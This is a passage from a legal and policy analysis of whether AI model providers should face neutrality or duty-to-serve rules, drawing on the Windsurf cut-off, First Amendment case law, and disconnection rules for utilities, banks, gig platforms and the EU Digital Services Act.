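Public-utility regulation goes further than a duty to serve. The government lets one company dominate a market but controls its prices and the quality of its service. The usual justification is natural monopoly, which Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, define by cost. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms that divide the work:

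C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two firms would produce. Water supply is an example, because a second network of pipes under the same streets would be wasteful. If a government regulated AI this way, officials would have to decide what a subscription should cost and how good the model behind it should be.

### Providers that compete with their own customers

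The Vanderbilt proposal in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) concerns foundation models, the large AI models on which developers build applications. The companies that sell access to these models also make their own applications and invest in other people's. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give Harvey better service than it gives competing legal start-ups. Ramzanali and Rajan do not show that it has done so, and Harvey also uses other companies' models.

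The AI neutrality proposal's main example is Windsurf, a coding assistant that ran largely on Claude and was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by April 2025. In early May, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to several Claude models within five days.

Anthropic gave two explanations for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. Its spokesperson said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Kaplan also mentioned limited computing resources. The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access rather than another customer's.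 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity, according to the news roundup *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Anthropic also sold Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf.

The cut-off, prompted by OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, led some frustrated users to leave for competitors. Windsurf soon found other suppliers for the older Claude models but still lacked the new Claude 4. The purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude.

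In January 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic restricted how xAI could use Claude through Cursor, the largest independent coding assistant. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of a gatekeeper's power, since Anthropic blocked a customer of its customer. This example is weaker than Windsurf because xAI develops models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic could plausibly worry that xAI would use Claude to improve them.

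### What the draft law would require

The draft statute attached to Ramzanali and Rajan's report would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, a phrase modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for telephone and other carriers. The rule would cover prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and available model versions. A provider's own applications and the companies it had invested in would count as customers, so OpenAI could not favour Harvey, in which it has invested. Providers could still charge more for faster service, provided this did not become a way to discriminate.

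The draft also names several practices that would always be illegal:

- bundling a model with a product that the customer does not need in order to use it
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and denial of service.

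The rule would bind anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, with no minimum size or market share. The draft defines a foundation model as AI that produces "outputs from a given set of inputs", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Congress could easily add a threshold. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have required regulators to designate the large platforms it covered.

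The exceptions let a provider refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary and anyone on a US sanctions or export-control list, so Anthropic could keep its ban on Chinese-controlled firms. Another exception is meant to protect measures against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but it is badly worded. It says that nothing in the law shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious activity. Read literally, this excuses a provider that does nothing about misuse but doesn't protect one that bans a fraudster. The report's main text makes clear that the exception is meant to protect providers that act against misuse, and a final bill would need to say so.

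The draft leaves open who would enforce it. Congress could give the job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, and could let state attorneys general and private parties sue. Private lawsuits would matter most to small developers, who cannot count on an agency to take up their case. Ramzanali and Rajan also considered three routes that need no new federal statute: an FTC regulation, court orders in antitrust cases, and voluntary promises. They expected a regulation to be challenged in court, antitrust suits to deal with only one company at a time, and voluntary promises to fail without political pressure.

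### A banned developer, a banned consumer and a refused request

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have, but the draft does not define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different position from an independent one. Anthropic could also point to its shortage of computing power, although the draft would have barred it from favouring Claude Code during the shortage. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI would have been strong evidence against Anthropic, but a more careful executive might not have made it.

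The rule would be much less help to a developer whom Anthropic banned because a few of her customers misused Claude. She would have to show that Anthropic treated similar developers more leniently, and the evidence would be in Anthropic's files. The draft would require Anthropic to publish its policies but not its record of applying them.

It is unclear whether consumers could use the rule. The report is about developers, but the draft protects "customers", which could include the freelance translator with her monthly subscription. But the rule would not help her if software wrongly flagged her account, because a provider that runs the same faulty software on everyone is not discriminating. The draft also contains no right to notice, reasons or an appeal, so it would not address the most common complaint about bans.

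A ban based on who the user is would be easier to challenge. If Anthropic banned a man in New Zealand because of his Russian passport, he could argue it treated him worse than his neighbours who used Claude in the same way. The exception for entities controlled by a foreign adversary would not obviously cover a private person living abroad.

A refused request is different because the customer keeps her account. If Claude refuses everyone who asks for an erotic scene, it treats customers alike and the neutrality rule has nothing to correct. The rule might apply where a provider relaxes its safeguards for chosen customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations. A small security firm that was left out could argue that it was just as trustworthy. Anthropic would then have to defend its criteria, which it has good reason to keep strict.

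The rule in each of these examples requires equal treatment but does not impose a duty to serve. A provider could comply by refusing everyone in the same position, or by no longer selling access to outside developers. Waite similarly allowed the warehouse owners to avoid regulation by no longer offering their warehouses for public use.

### Whether a model's output is the provider's speech

Thomas wrote his 2021 opinion in a case about Trump blocking critics on Twitter. The Court dismissed the case as moot after Trump left office. Thomas noted that Twitter had meanwhile removed Trump altogether. He suggested that legislators might have "strong arguments" for regulating dominant platforms as common carriers or public accommodations, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Can Congress stop Twitter from blocking users?* No other justice joined the opinion, and it is not binding.

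Goldman's *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump* objected that Twitter adds editorial value to what users write. The Zagat restaurant guides also relied on the public's comments, and nobody considered them common carriers. Thomas's argument was strongest for platforms that are valuable because so many people use them, such as Facebook. It is less persuasive for AI, since the translator gains little when her neighbours also use Claude.

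In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court majority took a view closer to Goldman's. Texas and Florida had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not worked out everything the laws covered. But it explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own standards, and that Texas could not override those choices merely to balance viewpoints.

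AI companies can reasonably argue that a model's output deserves similar protection. They write principles for how the model should answer and train it to follow them, much as Facebook writes standards for its feed. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" even to question whether "words strung together are speech".

But speech can be protected without being the company's own. No one at Anthropic chooses the sentences Claude writes for the translator, and a different prompt would have produced different ones. In *Moody*, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts those are. The Court also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds based only on users' behavior, and the JOLT Digest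 reported that judges in cases against Meta and TikTok had since relied on that open question. The providers' contracts also weaken their position by making the user solely responsible for the output. A company would look inconsistent if it called the text its own speech in one lawsuit and the customer's responsibility in another.

A neutrality rule might survive even if the output is the provider's speech. Under *Moody*, forcing a business to provide a forum for others raises a First Amendment problem only if it alters or disrupts the business's own expression. Selling Claude to Windsurf at the usual price and speed would not affect what Claude writes. A law requiring Claude to argue both sides of every political question would probably fail for the same reason as the Texas law, because it would greatly change Claude's output. Ordering Anthropic to take back a banned user falls between these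 cases. Anthropic could compare itself to a ghostwriter whom a court forces to accept a client, but a ghostwriter chooses her clients individually, while Anthropic lets almost anyone sign up.

*Moody* also bears on whether a law could make providers explain their bans. Both state laws required platforms to give users reasons for removing posts. One appeals court thought explaining "millions" of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while another thought the platforms could expand their existing complaint systems. The Supreme Court told both courts to consider, for each service covered, whether the duty unduly burdened expression. A law limited to account bans would be easier to defend, since even Anthropic's bans averaged only about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026.

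### The end of federal net neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan based their proposal on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful content. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, 2015 and 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 rules on 2 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025).

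The dispute depended on definitions in the Communications Act. Providers of a "telecommunications service" are regulated as common carriers, while the FCC has little power over an "information service." The FCC had switched broadband between the two categories, and judges had accepted each reasonable reading. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies and decide for themselves what a statute means. The Sixth Circuit then held that broadband is an information service because it offers customers a "capability" for obtaining and using information.

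That reasoning makes it very unlikely that the FCC could regulate AI models as common carriers under existing law. The statutory definition includes a capability for "generating" and "processing" information through telecommunications, which fits a chatbot better than a broadband line. An FTC regulation would rest on a different statute but face the same unsympathetic judges. The ruling therefore supports the approach preferred in the proposal, a new act of Congress.

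States could also pass AI neutrality laws. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, and appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state law in a field where it has no authority. Such a law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and Congress could override it.

### How easily customers can switch

A duty to serve is hardest to justify when customers have good alternatives, and Goldstein and Salib argue that AI customers do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each plausibly had the best model at some point in recent years. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for its stronger successor, GPT-5, in August 2025.

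Companies just behind the leaders keep prices down. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12.5 million in two years. They say that models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run, trail the best models by about six months.

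They also compare the cost of training with the size of the market. Suppose, using their rough figures, that a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users. If two companies each trained such a model and split the users, the total would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. One firm would still be cheaper by the strict definition, but paying 17% more could be worthwhile if competition produces better and cheaper models.

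Ramzanali and Rajan draw a different conclusion from the state of the market. They cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of spending on API access in 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The market is concentrated, but OpenAI had half of it at the end of 2023 and did not keep its lead. They answer that a series of short monopolies can also do damage, because a start-up may not survive the months when one provider is ahead.

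Customers quickly went back to other models after the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, which gives Goldstein and Salib some support, although those customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. Windsurf's experience is evidence against their view, because some of its users left when they wanted Claude, even though it could still offer models from OpenAI and Google.

Justice Thomas suggested a useful test for such cases, writing that for market power "what matters is whether alternatives are comparable" (quoted in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Justice Thomas on Controlling the Tech Giants*). Goldstein and Salib argue that differences between models also make monopoly less likely, because customers with different tastes will support several companies. But the same differences make each model harder to replace for someone who depends on it.

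For most consumers, including the translator, the alternatives are probably comparable. Switching is harder for a developer, who has to retest her product on the new model. Downloadable models are another option, but the user needs suitable hardware or a hosting company, which has its own terms of service. Some of these models, such as Meta's Llama, also have restrictive licences.

Competition helps only if another provider will accept the customer. If several companies relied on the same fraud signals or shared lists of banned users, the translator could be refused by every provider, even in a market with many sellers. Average prices and market shares would not reveal this. There is no good evidence that it happens often, but a targeted duty to serve would suit this problem better than it would suit the market as a whole.

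### Acting early, waiting or building a public service

Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from a lead. Utility regulation would put officials in charge of quality while leading experts still disagree about how to build better models. Goldstein and Salib think it is better to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

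This is a strong argument against controlling prices and quality, but it has little bearing on the neutrality proposal, because Anthropic would still decide what to build and what to charge under a neutrality rule. Goldstein and Salib also set aside vertical integration, where a company operates at several levels of an industry, and acknowledge this as a disadvantage of their approach. Windsurf's complaint was about vertical integration, since Anthropic both supplied Windsurf and competed with it.

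Even a modest rule would have drawbacks. Companies would argue in court over which customers are similar and which discounts are reasonable, and large firms can afford that litigation better than small ones. Some providers might keep their best models for their own products. Supporters of early action reply that a company that has already taken over the market will have more money and influence to resist regulation. That is a reason to write a rule soon, but a narrow ban on cutting off competitors would address most of the documented harm at less risk than a general duty to serve.

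A government could instead offer its own AI service, known as a public option. Goldstein and Salib doubt this would achieve much. Private companies already invest enormous sums, and Meta has reportedly offered engineers pay packages of $100 million. A state laboratory would struggle to hire such engineers and might displace private investment. But Goldstein and Salib would support a public project with a goal the market neglects.

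Serving people whom private companies refuse could be such a goal, and it would not require the best model. If models six months behind the leaders are as cheap as Goldstein and Salib say, a public agency or library could run one without competing for the most expensive engineers. It would still have to pay for the computing needed to answer users, which could be expensive if millions signed up.

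A user banned from a public service could also invoke the First Amendment, because the ban would be state action, and she might be entitled to notice and a hearing. But the government would hold her private conversations, and many people would trust it less than a company. Politicians might also try to influence the model's answers. A public option would therefore be more attractive as a fallback than as the main provider.

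### Serving everyone and stopping dangerous use

A duty to serve has always allowed some refusals. An innkeeper could turn away a violent guest, and a railway could refuse dangerous cargo. An AI provider with such a duty could ban someone for fraud or planning an attack, as long as it applied the same rule to others. It could also refuse a dangerous request without closing the account.

The difficult cases involve conduct that is legal but worrying. A student who repeatedly asks how a virus spreads may be curious or may be preparing a weapon. The draft's exceptions mention malicious, fraudulent and illegal activity, and her questions may be none of these. Anthropic would have to argue that treating her differently out of caution about biological weapons is not "unreasonable". A court would probably agree, but a clear exception for serious risks to other people would be safer than leaving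 the company to guess.

Providers could easily use an exception that broad as an excuse. Anthropic told Windsurf that it was short of capacity, and another provider could call a competitor a security risk. Some of those claims would be true, because a rival can use a model's answers to train its own model. The provider should have to prove its reason, since the customer cannot know what the provider's systems detected. Someone outside the company would need to see the evidence, in confidence if necessary.

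Liability is a further obstacle, because a company that must serve people it distrusts could still face lawsuits like Doe's when one of them hurts somebody. Thomas observed that governments have sometimes given common carriers special protection in return for their duties. Telegraph companies, for instance, were liable for passing on a defamatory message only if they knew or had reason to know it was defamatory. A similar rule for AI could protect a provider that restored an account after a careful review, but leave it liable if it ignored a warning as specific as the one Doe sent to OpenAI.

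## Rules on cut-offs in electricity, banking and gig work

A duty to accept customers does little to protect them if the provider can easily drop them later. Lawmakers have therefore also limited how electricity companies, banks and gig platforms cut people off. For electricity, the US Constitution provided some of these limits, but only where a public body owned the supplier.

### A private supplier and a city supplier

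Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, bought electricity from Metropolitan Edison, a private company. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974) recounts that the company had closed her first account over unpaid bills and then supplied the house under another occupant's name. He left in August 1971 and nobody paid after that, though Jackson said she received no bills. In October an employee told her that someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, later identified as her 12-year-old son. Four days later the company cut off her electricity without further notice.

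Jackson wanted a court to keep the power on until she had received notice, a hearing and a chance to pay what she owed. She argued that the company was linked to the state by its monopoly, the essential service it provided, and the regulator's approval of its tariff (the document containing its terms). She lost by six votes to three because the Court held that the disconnection was not state action.

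Justice William Rehnquist rejected all three arguments. He saw no connection between the monopoly and the disconnection. State law required the company, not the state, to supply electricity. The regulator had let the disconnection clause stand without examining it, which was not the same as ordering the practice. He reasoned that if providing something essential were enough, doctors, lawyers and a grocer selling milk would all be state actors.

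Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint two of the dissents in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*. Justice William Douglas objected that the majority had dismissed each link between the utility and the state separately when it should have weighed them together. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that freeing private bodies from constitutional duties can preserve variety and choice, but saw no such benefit "when the private company is the only electric company in town". He also feared that the majority's reasoning would let a utility refuse Black customers. His point about choice is strong for electricity but weaker for AI, which has several competing suppliers.

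Willie and Mary Craft of Memphis, Tennessee, bought their power from the city. Their house had once been a duplex and still had two sets of meters, so they got two bills a month. A contractor they hired to combine the meters did the job badly, and the double billing continued. The utility cut them off five times in about a year. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her how to take the dispute further.

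In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the utility had denied its customers, the Crafts, due process. Because the city owned the utility, its conduct counted as state action. The Crafts also had to show that they had a right to continued service. They had one because Tennessee law allowed a utility to disconnect people only for a good reason, such as failing to pay a bill they owed. Customers of a supplier that may stop service for any reason would probably have no such right, even if the government owned the supplier.

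The Court required the utility to explain in its notice how to dispute a bill and, before disconnecting customers, to offer them a meeting with an employee who could correct mistakes. The utility had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 but had never sent customers a description of the process. The Court did not decide whether customers could also demand an impartial decision-maker or a written decision.

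The dissenters thought a homeowner did not need to be told how to complain about a bill, and could pay it and then claim a refund. The majority replied that many households cannot afford an unexpected bill, and that the sums in dispute are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

The ruling seems to have been workable. Frierson Graves, who had argued the utility's case and lost, later wrote a guide for other city utilities. *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause as Applied to Municipal Utilities* (Graves, 1980) included the notices and procedures that Memphis had adopted because of the ruling.

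### How much procedure is enough

To decide what the Crafts should have received, the Court used a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, according to the Social Security Administration's copy of the ruling. A state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health in 1972, and the government later stopped the payments. The test has three factors:

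- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Judges do not put numbers on these factors, but the reasoning resembles a simple comparison. An extra safeguard is worth having if:

loss from a wrongful cut-off × reduction in the chance of one > cost of the safeguard

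Suppose a wrongful cut-off costs a household $400 in spoiled food and missed work, and a meeting costs the utility $20. Meetings are then worthwhile if every 20 of them prevent more than one wrongful cut-off. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out any danger to health.

All three factors favoured the Crafts. Losing heat or water even briefly can threaten health. The utility relied on computers that made billing errors, and the Court cited a finding that 16% of the complaints that New York's regulator investigated led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. A meeting would burden the utility little, because it already allowed at least 30 days between sending a bill and disconnecting the customer, and it could still disconnect people who turned out to owe the money.

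Like Anthropic's overturn rate, the 16% figure covers only people who complained, so it is not the error rate for all bills. The second factor often depends on information that only the provider has, so a customer may struggle to prove that the provider's procedure is unreliable.

Eldridge lost under the same test. The Court held that the government could stop his disability benefits before a full hearing because eligibility did not depend on being poor, the decisions rested largely on medical reports, and someone who won later would receive back pay. But later payment cannot undo a week that a family has spent without heating, which is why the Court has called the loss of an essential service "a uniquely final deprivation".

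### Pennsylvania's disconnection rules

After these rulings, a customer's constitutional rights depended on who owned the power company, although losing heat is just as dangerous in either case. Pennsylvania dealt with this in June 1978, about six weeks after the Memphis decision, when its Public Utility Commission (PUC) adopted rules that also cover private companies such as Metropolitan Edison.

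The Pennsylvania Code's *Subchapter E. Termination of Service* contains these rules, which the PUC has since amended several times. A company may disconnect a household, after notice, for an unpaid bill that is not in dispute, an unpaid deposit, refusing access to the meter, or breaking a payment plan. It must then follow three steps:

1. At least 10 days beforehand, it sends a written notice with the reason, the amount owed, and how to complain to the company and then to the PUC.
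2. At least three days beforehand, it tries to reach the customer by phone, in person or, if she has agreed, electronically.
3. Immediately before disconnecting, an employee tries to speak to an adult at the home, and must stop if there is evidence that someone has paid, is seriously ill or has a dispute pending.

The company cannot send the notice during an unresolved dispute over the same matter, but the customer must keep paying any part of the bill she accepts. It may disconnect people only from Monday to Thursday, and only if it can take payment and restore service that day and the next. It may not threaten a disconnection it does not intend to carry out.

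If a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant certifies that losing service would make an illness worse, the company must keep the supply on for a time. The medical professional alone decides whether the condition qualifies, not the company, which has a financial interest in the decision.

From December to March, gas and electricity companies need the PUC's permission to cut off poorer households for non-payment. WHYY's *A Pa. utility shutoff law is expiring* put the monthly income limits, based on 2024 poverty guidelines, at $3,137 for one person and $6,500 for a family of four.

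A company can disconnect a customer immediately for fraud, unauthorised use, tampering with equipment, or breaches that endanger people or the network. It must try to give notice afterwards. Jackson might have lost her power just as quickly under these rules, because the company had found signs of tampering. But she denied knowing about it, and the rule covers only tampering by the customer. She could at least have taken that question to the PUC.

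The rules also require companies to report their cut-offs every month, so outsiders can see some of the rules' effects. According to the Pennsylvania PUC's *Terminations and Reconnections* (2026), electricity, gas and water companies disconnected customers for non-payment 414,669 times in 2025, 9.9% more than in 2024. Metropolitan Edison made 36,830 of these cut-offs. Only about 2% of the year's cut-offs took place in January, February, March and December, so the winter protection appears to work. PECO, which disconnected customers more often than any other electricity company, made no cut-offs from January to March and 14,838 in April, which suggests that it had postponed many of them.

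Companies also reconnected customers about 324,000 times that year, though the figures do not include how long those customers had gone without service. Cut-offs rose further in 2026. The Pennsylvania PUC reported 234,404 by the end of July, 1.5% more than in the same months of 2025.

Notice and a fair hearing help people who were billed wrongly but do little for those who cannot afford what they owe. In the National Consumer Law Center press release *Pennsylvania Can Bring Down Unaffordable Utility Bills*, Rouzer (2026) estimated that about a quarter of Pennsylvania households had incomes at or below 150% of the federal poverty level. The centre and a local legal aid group want longer payment plans and a summer ban on cut-offs for households earning up to three times the poverty level.

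Legislators can also weaken a regulator while promising to protect customers. In 2004 Pennsylvania passed Chapter 14, a law whose stated subject is "protecting responsible customers" (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2023). Patrick Cicero, a lawyer for low-income customers, told the Bucks County Beacon that it "put handcuffs on the commission" by restricting its power to order long payment plans and to limit deposits and reconnection fees. Senator Steve Santarsiero, who voted to bring the law back, thought customers could lose protections without it.

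Pennsylvania's Chapter 14 expired at the end of 2024. The Pennsylvania PUC announced in *PUC Reaffirms Commitment to Utility Consumer Protections* (2024) that the existing safeguards would continue, and its policy statement explained that its own disconnection rules remained in effect until amended. In February 2026 it voted four to one to propose adding further protections to those rules, according to its *PUC Advances Proposed Rulemaking to Codify Key Consumer Protections* (2026). IRRC's *Regulation #57-348* (2026) shows that the final version is not due until August 2028. By May 2026 each house of the legislature had also passed its own bill to revive Chapter 14.

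### Closing a bank account

Someone without a bank account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent. Banks, unlike most electricity networks, compete for customers, but they may all turn away a person who has no fixed address or whose papers are hard to check.

The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including homeless people and asylum seekers, a right to a basic payment account. The account must let them deposit and withdraw money, make transfers and pay by card, either free or for a reasonable fee. A bank must decide on a complete application within 10 business days and normally has to explain a refusal in writing.

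The directive also limits when a bank can close a basic account. The bank may do so mainly when the customer has deliberately used the account for illegal purposes, given false information in the application, made no transactions for two years, left the EU, or opened a second suitable account. Member states may add a few narrow grounds. For most closures the bank must give two months' written notice with reasons, but it can close the account immediately for illegal use or false information. These limits come close to a duty to serve, since a bank cannot drop a customer merely because she is unprofitable.

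Crime is the main exception. A bank must refuse to open an account if doing so would break money-laundering rules, and it may withhold its reasons if giving them would conflict with those rules or with national security. Withholding reasons can stop a launderer from moving the money in time, but it leaves an innocent customer in the same position as an AI user banned without reasons.

Before the directive, the European Commission estimated that about 58 million people over 15 in the EU had no payment account. More Europeans have accounts now, but it is hard to credit the directive alone, since employers and shops have also moved away from cash.

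In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage revealed that the private bank Coutts was closing his accounts, and internal documents showed that the bank had discussed his political views as well as commercial reasons. Britain strengthened its rules after the dispute. Under regulations in force since 28 April 2026, banks and other payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure, up from two months, and a sufficiently detailed explanation. The customer can then complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and independent of the bank.

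The British rule has exceptions, including for suspected serious crime and for cases where the law forbids an explanation. It also applies only to contracts made since it took effect. It is too recent for there to be good evidence on whether it has prevented mistaken closures.

Judging by earlier figures, the exception for crime could matter more than the political disputes that prompted the rule. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, asked 34 firms about account closures in the year to June 2023. None reported closing an account mainly because of the customer's political views, but this is weak evidence because the firms were describing their own conduct. The regulator also recorded about 343,000 closures over financial crime concerns in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. If banks can use the exception in most such cases, many of the customers who most need an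 explanation will not get one.

In the United States, President Trump, who had accused large banks of turning him away, signed an executive order on 7 August 2025 against what he called "politicized or unlawful debanking". It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to press it to drop customers. Regulators also had to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, religion or lawful business, and could penalise those banks. Laws against fraud and money laundering still applied.

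The order does little for customers directly. It did not give them notice, reasons or a right to sue, and a later president could revoke it. In December 2025 one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, published preliminary findings that nine large banks had restricted services to lawful industries such as oil and gas, firearms and tobacco between 2020 and 2023. This is evidence that banks had such policies, but it does not show how many ordinary people lost accounts or whether the order helped any of them.

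### Deactivating gig workers

People who deliver food through an app lose their job when the company closes their account, which companies call deactivation. Most of these workers are legally self-employed, so the laws that protect employees against unfair dismissal usually do not cover them.

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers delivery and other app-based work, while a state law covers drivers who carry passengers. A company must have a written deactivation policy that is reasonably related to running its service safely and efficiently. It must normally give 14 days' notice, explain its reasons and provide the records it relied on. The worker can challenge the decision, and a human must review it.

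The ordinance also bars a company from deactivating someone mainly because of average customer ratings or because she turned down jobs. The company's investigation must be fair, and the penalty must be proportionate. The right to see the records is especially valuable, because a courier accused of stealing a meal can check the time and address against her own phone.

A company can deactivate a worker immediately for "egregious misconduct", such as assault, theft or fraud, because waiting 14 days could put customers in danger. The worker still has a right to challenge the decision afterwards. Sharing records is also harder in these cases, since a harassment complaint could identify the customer to a courier who knows the customer's address.

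Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued Seattle before the ordinance took effect. They argued that it forced them to speak by making them write policies and notices to the city's specifications, and that phrases such as "reasonably related" were too vague. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the ordinance while the case continued. She saw it mainly as a regulation of business conduct, and the required disclosures as a consequence of that regulation. Her decision was not a final judgment, and the companies appealed it.

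The gig companies' free speech argument resembles the one social media companies made in *Moody* against having to explain why they removed posts. It is weaker here because a company that stops giving a courier deliveries is not choosing which opinions to publish.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers many more people. When the Commission proposed the directive in 2021, it estimated that more than 28 million people in the EU worked through digital platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is no useful evidence of its effects yet.

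The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and adequately supported reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker. These protections also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed.

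Seattle's rules give a worker more time to respond, while the EU directive requires a person rather than software to make the initial decision. That requirement will achieve little if an employee approves hundreds of the software's recommendations an hour. To prevent this, the directive also requires platforms to assign enough people with the training and authority to overrule the software, but inspectors would have to check that platforms comply.

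### Why lawmakers acted

| | Pennsylvania utilities | Bank accounts in the EU and UK | Seattle gig work | EU platform work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Short list, mainly non-payment | EU basic accounts: short list; UK: wide choice | Must relate to safe and efficient service | No general list |
| Notice | 10 days, plus attempted contact 3 days before | EU basic accounts: usually two months; UK: 90 days | 14 days | Reasons by the day it takes effect |
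| First review | Company | Bank | Human reviewer at the company | Human reviewer at the company |
| Outside review | Public Utility Commission | Complaints body or ombudsman | City labour office | National authorities and courts |
| Immediate action | Fraud, tampering, danger | EU: illegal use, false information; UK: suspected serious crime | Egregious misconduct | No advance notice required |

The case for protection is clearest in electricity, because a cut-off can endanger customers' health and they usually cannot connect to another network. Pennsylvania already had a regulator with power over electricity companies' terms, so it could add disconnection rules without first deciding whether to regulate the companies at all.

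Lawmakers regulated banking and gig work even though neither was a monopoly. Most people can choose between several banks, and a courier can often sign up with a second app. The EU acted on bank accounts because millions of people had none, and on platform work partly because software was making decisions about people's income. Both reasons concern how badly exclusion hurts a person, and the number of competitors is a poor measure of that harm.

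Politics affected both the timing and the content of these rules. British banks had been closing accounts in much greater numbers for years before the Farage dispute, but the government promised longer notice only after it. The American order focused on political and religious discrimination, a grievance of the president who signed it. In Seattle, gig workers and their supporters had campaigned for protection. People who lose their accounts one at a time, without fame or an organisation behind them, find it harder to get a law passed, even if there are many of them.

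## European rules and proposals for due process in AI access

The laws on power cuts, bank accounts and gig work each apply to one industry, while the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for account suspensions across many online services. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for social networks, marketplaces and other services that carry their users' material, and legal scholars disagree about how much of it protects someone who loses access to a chatbot.

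### What the Digital Services Act requires

The broadest category in the *Digital Services Act* (DSA) is the intermediary service, which transmits or stores information for its users. A hosting service is an intermediary that stores information at a user's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information public. The DSA places the most obligations toward banned users on online platforms and the fewest on ordinary intermediaries.

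| Article | Services it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | All intermediary services | A contact point for users that does not rely solely on automated tools |
| 14 | All intermediary services | Clear terms, and enforcement that is diligent, objective, proportionate and mindful of users' fundamental rights |
| 17 | Hosting services | A specific statement of reasons for suspending or closing an account |
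| 20 | Online platforms | A free internal complaint for at least six months, which software alone may not decide |
| 21 | Online platforms | Access to a certified outside dispute body, whose decisions are not binding |
| 23 | Online platforms | A warning, then suspension for a reasonable period, for people who often post manifestly illegal material |

The statement of reasons must include the facts the company relied on, the law or contract clause it applied, whether it used software, and how the user can challenge the decision. Citing only a usage policy would not be enough. But Article 17 applies only when a company acts because of information the user provided, so it may not cover a ban based on the user's location. Companies also do not have to send a statement to people who spread deceptive advertising in bulk.

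Article 23 covers few of the penalties platforms impose, because it concerns illegal material. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms of service. The main limit on penalties in those cases is the Article 14 duty to act proportionately.

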